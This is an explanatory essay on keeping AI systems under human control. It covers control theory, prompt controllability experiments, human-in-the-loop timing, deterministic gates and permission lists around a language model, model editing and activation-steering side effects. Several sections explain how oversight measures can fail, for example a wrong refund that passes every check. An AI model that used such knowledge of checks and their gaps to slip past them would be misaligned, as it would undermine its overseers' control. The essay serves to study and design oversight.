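Without control, a value of 0.1 would typically grow to around 100 in ten steps. But if the operator measures x and sets u to -2x, the doubling cancels and x' equals w, so x stays within 0.1 of zero from the next step on. No one can predict the next value exactly, but for most purposes that doesn't matter.

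This control depends on all four conditions, and changing the numbers shows what happens when each one is weaker:

- **Influence.** Suppose u can't go beyond 1 in either direction. Leaving w aside, the operator can bring x down from 0.8, because 1.6 - 1 is 0.6. At 1.6 it is too late, because 3.2 - 1 is 2.2. Kalman noted that when inputs have a limit, an unstable part of a linear system is controllable only from a limited range of states.
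- **Observation.** If the gauge is wrong by up to 0.05, the operator's correction is wrong by up to twice that, and x stays within 0.2 instead of 0.1.
- **Model.** If the true multiplier is 2.3 and the operator still assumes 2, then x' = 0.3x + w, and x settles to within 0.15. If the true multiplier is 3.2, then x' = 1.2x + w, and x grows despite the corrections.
- **Time.** If each reading arrives one step late and the operator treats it as current, the corrections make x swing ever more widely. Someone who uses the model to work out the current value from the late reading and the last input can still keep x within 0.3.

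The operator can keep control with a somewhat inaccurate model, and a more accurate model can make up for some delay. A larger disturbance would make x vary more widely, but the operator would lose control only if the inputs were too weak to counter the disturbance.

### What it means for people to be in control

Engineers usually start with a goal that someone has already set, such as keeping x near zero. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability both to set achievable goals and to reach them reliably. The definition excludes anything that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

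One account of control lists four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system they use must have enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which the cybernetics pioneer Ashby called requisite variety. A thermostat lacks this capacity if its heater is too weak for a blizzard or if it measures the temperature too rarely to keep up with changes. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit together well enough.

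The person or device controlling a system needs a good model of it, but doesn't need the system to be deterministic or a full explanation of every part. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment.

This definition covers more than control over a machine. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of things they care about even if no AI system gains control, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. They leave the meaning of "reliably" to each context, so the definition alone can't determine whether a particular chatbot is under control. It does help explain a common trade-off, in which rules that constrain part of a system also limit how that part can respond to the unexpected. For instance, a delivery company that fixes every detail of a route prevents its drivers from going around a closed road.

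### How far prompts control a language model

People usually influence a language model through prompts. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used control theory to test how much control prompts give. In their main experiment, they asked three small open models for stories at various levels of formality from 0 to 1. A separate program scored each story, and the next prompt included feedback on whether the story had been too formal or too informal. They counted a level as controllable if at least 90% of opening lines could lead to a story within 0.1 of it.

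With no examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach every level of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot when told to correct their formality. Success also depended on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request, but it often missed the requested formality.

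Greedy decoding and sampling gave the same general pattern of results, so removing chance did not make these models noticeably more controllable. Larger models were more controllable, but even one with 14 billion parameters, given no examples and only one turn, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. The leading models of 2026 are far larger and would probably do much better.

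The method doesn't require any knowledge of a model's internals, and it works whether or not the model is deterministic. Suppose there are N possible results, and a tester wants to find every one that at least a share p of prompts would produce. The chance of missing any of them in m independent trials is at most

N × (1 - p)^m

With ten levels of formality and a share of 5%, 104 trials bring this below 5%. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts and opening lines in the test.

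### Time to intervene

A person who has to approve each action can control a system without being able to explain it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an opaque program that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the program only makes recommendations, a guard can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If the same program controls a weapon that is out of its operators' communication range, nobody can stop the mistake.

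Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee this protection. The person may understand too little to notice the error, trust the machine too readily, or react too slowly. Wood and Rebera point out that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. Deterministic execution doesn't remove any of these limits. For example, a deterministic trading program can still make a bad trade before anyone can react.

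### Deterministic software around a language model

Ordinary software can react in time, so developers often put it between a language model and the outside world. The table shows four common measures, using the example of an online shop where a model handles refund requests.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed workflow: code looks up the order, asks the model for a decision, checks it and then pays | No step is left out or out of order | The model misreads the complaint |
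| Permission list: the model may request order details and refunds, and nothing else | The model can't change an address or delete an account | It requests a refund for the wrong item |
| Format check: the amount must be a number no higher than the order's price, with a reason from a set list | The payment software always receives a valid request | The amount or the reason is wrong |
| Rule-based gate: any refund above £50 waits for an employee | No large refund goes out without approval | A wrong refund of £40 goes out |

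A customer writes that the blue mug arrived safely but the red one is in pieces. The model requests a £12 refund for the blue mug instead of £18 for the red one. The steps are in order, the action is on the allowed list, the format is valid and the amount is below £50, so the request passes the checks and the shop pays the wrong refund.

These measures can still put a firm limit on the damage. If the gate also stops automatic refunds once they reach £1,000 in a day, the shop can't lose more than that a day to wrong refunds. Like the limit on insulin doses, this holds even if nobody understands the model, and whether or not the model samples its answers. The limit works only if the gate's code is correct and the model has no other way to pay.

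### The case for moving decisions into code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a design of this kind, in which code determines when to call the model and sets limits on its output, while the model works out how to do each sub-task. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and the order of steps belong in code, and that language models should handle summaries and judgement calls. If a model has to read 20 web pages and also controls the process, it may stop after 17, whereas a loop in code will go through all 20.

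Using code for routine decisions can make a job much more likely to succeed. Suppose a job involves 80 routine decisions about what to do next and 20 judgement calls, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete 0.99^100, or about 37%, of jobs without a mistake. If code makes the 80 routine decisions correctly, the figure rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. The other 18% of jobs fail because the model still gets at least one judgement call wrong.

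*LLM-as-Code* calls it a "category error" to give deterministic steps to a probabilistic system, and says that sampling can't guarantee correct loops. But chance is only part of the problem. A model told to visit every page on a list might stop after page 17 every time, even with greedy decoding and exactly repeatable arithmetic. Code is better here because a programmer can state that rule in the program and check that the program follows it.

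*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania et al., 2026) tested how well AI coding agents could build complete customer-service systems from a business's records, an existing codebase and a simulated client with requirements. The finished systems then had to serve simulated customers. Systems built by the best agent, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of these tests, while reference systems written by experts passed 82.2%. The agents often searched the records superficially, asked the client almost nothing and kept the first design that ran. The gap shows how much depends on the design around a model, although even the expert systems failed more than one test in six. The benchmark did not compare fixed workflows with other designs.

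*Phionyx* (Abak, 2026) tests rule-based gates more directly. Its system passes a language model's output through 46 fixed steps, which include safety checks and can weaken or withhold a response. The control signals were identical across 100 repeated runs. This is evidence that the gates are repeatable, but not that they make good decisions. Abak was also testing his own system.

Phionyx treats the model's output as a noisy measurement, and Abak says the control signals stay reproducible despite variation in the model. That holds only if the variation doesn't change the rules' results. Suppose a gate blocks any request the model rates above 0.5 for risk. If the model rates the same request 0.49 in one run and 0.51 in the next, the gate will apply its rule correctly both times but allow the request in the first run and block it in the second.

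### Whether the model still makes the decisions that matter

In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) object that a model which needs a "deterministic shell" was the wrong choice for the job. They mean tasks such as setting an insurer's reserves, where a regulator may want to trace a figure back to the original records. They propose training models directly on such records and using language models only to translate people's questions and explain the results. All three work for a company developing this alternative.

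The objection to surrounding a language model with checks is strong when an exact method exists. If a program can add up an insurer's claims, there is no reason to have a language model estimate the total, however many checks surround it. But the objection goes too far as a general rule, because engineers routinely add protection to useful machines, such as safety valves on boilers. The proposed alternative also leaves some important decisions to a language model. If a manager asks for "losses in Florida last year", the model has to decide whether that means losses from storms that happened last year or claims that the company paid last year. If it chooses the wrong meaning, the manager can get the wrong figure even though the calculation is exact and traceable.

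How much the surrounding software helps depends on where the harm comes from. In the refund example, most of the harm is money leaving the shop, which code can measure and cap. When a model screens job applications, the harm comes from the model's judgement. A format check can ensure that the answer is either "invite" or "reject", but every unfair rejection will pass it. Code can send all rejections to a person, but this helps only if that person has time to read the applications.

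The software also has to handle cases its designers didn't foresee. A workflow built for refunds can't handle a customer who wants to exchange a mug. The shop can pass such requests to its staff or keep adding branches, but many branches and exceptions may become as hard to change as XCON's rules.

### Editing facts in a network's weights

Developers can also try to change the model itself. Model editing alters selected weights so that a network gives a new answer to a particular question, without a new round of full training. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive, Ana, with Ben. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) lists four properties that researchers usually test:

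- **Reliability:** the model names Ben when asked for the chief executive.
- **Generalisation:** it also names Ben when someone asks who runs the company.
- **Locality:** its answers about other companies stay the same.
- **Portability:** when asked where the chief executive studied, it gives Ben's university.

Many reported successes depend on an easy version of the first test. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), the usual measure checks only whether the edited model assigns the new fact a higher probability than the old one. If the new answer, Ben, has a probability of 3%, the old answer, Ana, 2%, and some other name 60%, the edit counts as a success even though the model will usually give the wrong name. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) notes that an edited model may also state the new fact and then revert to the old one a sentence later.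 It therefore counts an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and never mention the old one.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* found that leading methods for editing models had limited effect under realistic conditions. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), which reviews earlier criticism, reports that changing 1% of a model's parameters can sharply reduce its performance on other tasks, and that editing can worsen racial and gender bias. It recommends giving the model the new information as text instead. Text is easier to check and reverse, although the model may still misread it.

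### Steering and its side effects

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. To make a model more concise, for example, researchers compare its average activations on prompts that encourage concise answers with those on prompts that discourage them. The difference gives a direction, v. At one layer, the software then replaces the activations h with

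h + α × n × v

where n adjusts for the usual size of activations in that layer and α sets the strength.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. The researchers defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, and tried to steer each one in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 47 and 52 behaviours responded reliably, depending on the model. For each of these, the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

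Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. Most changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the largest in one model exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects were not just a result of disturbing the network. The scores are less certain, because human ratings reproduced the ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours, although a second language model largely agreed with the first.

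The side effects of steering often depended on which of two behaviours was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Where two behaviours each affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Researchers had often tried to predict side effects from the similarity between two steering directions. That can't work for pairs with opposite effects, because the similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

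Ong and colleagues instead estimated how a push at one layer changes by the time it reaches a later one. If v is the push and W is the estimated change between the layers, Wv is the push expected at the later layer. They used r for a list of numbers that detects a behaviour at that layer, and forecast the push's effect on the behaviour by multiplying Wv and r entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose v is (1, 0) and r for thoroughness is (0.4, 1.5). Multiplying v and r in the same way gives 0.4, which suggests the push will increase thoroughness. But if Wv is (0.5, -0.2), the forecast is 0.5 × 0.4 - 0.2 × 1.5 = -0.1, which is a decrease.

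For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be strongest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It needed only ordinary, unsteered text to make these predictions, but it still got at least one in five of the directions wrong, even with full access to the weights and activations.

The results also suggest that steering offers fewer independent controls than there are steerable behaviours. By one standard measure, the effects of all the directions varied in only about five independent ways. The main one, how long and detailed the answers were, accounted for about 64% of the variation. An operator with 50 settings may therefore be unable to adjust 50 behaviours separately. Weaker differences between the directions remained, so some finer adjustment may be possible.

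*SteeringSafety* (2025) found that side effects also depend on the kind of behaviour. Social behaviour and moral judgement changed most, by more than 10% on the benchmark's scale in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Attempts to reduce false statements shifted political views in opposite directions in different models, and reducing one type of bias sometimes made another worse.

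Making a model's execution deterministic wouldn't remove these side effects, since steering changes the token scores themselves. An operator who notices them can stop adding the direction, which undoes steering at once, or load a saved copy of the weights to undo an edit. But comparing answers before and after a change reveals only the side effects that someone chose to measure. Ong and colleagues had to generate about 128,000 answers per model to map the effects on 67 behaviours.
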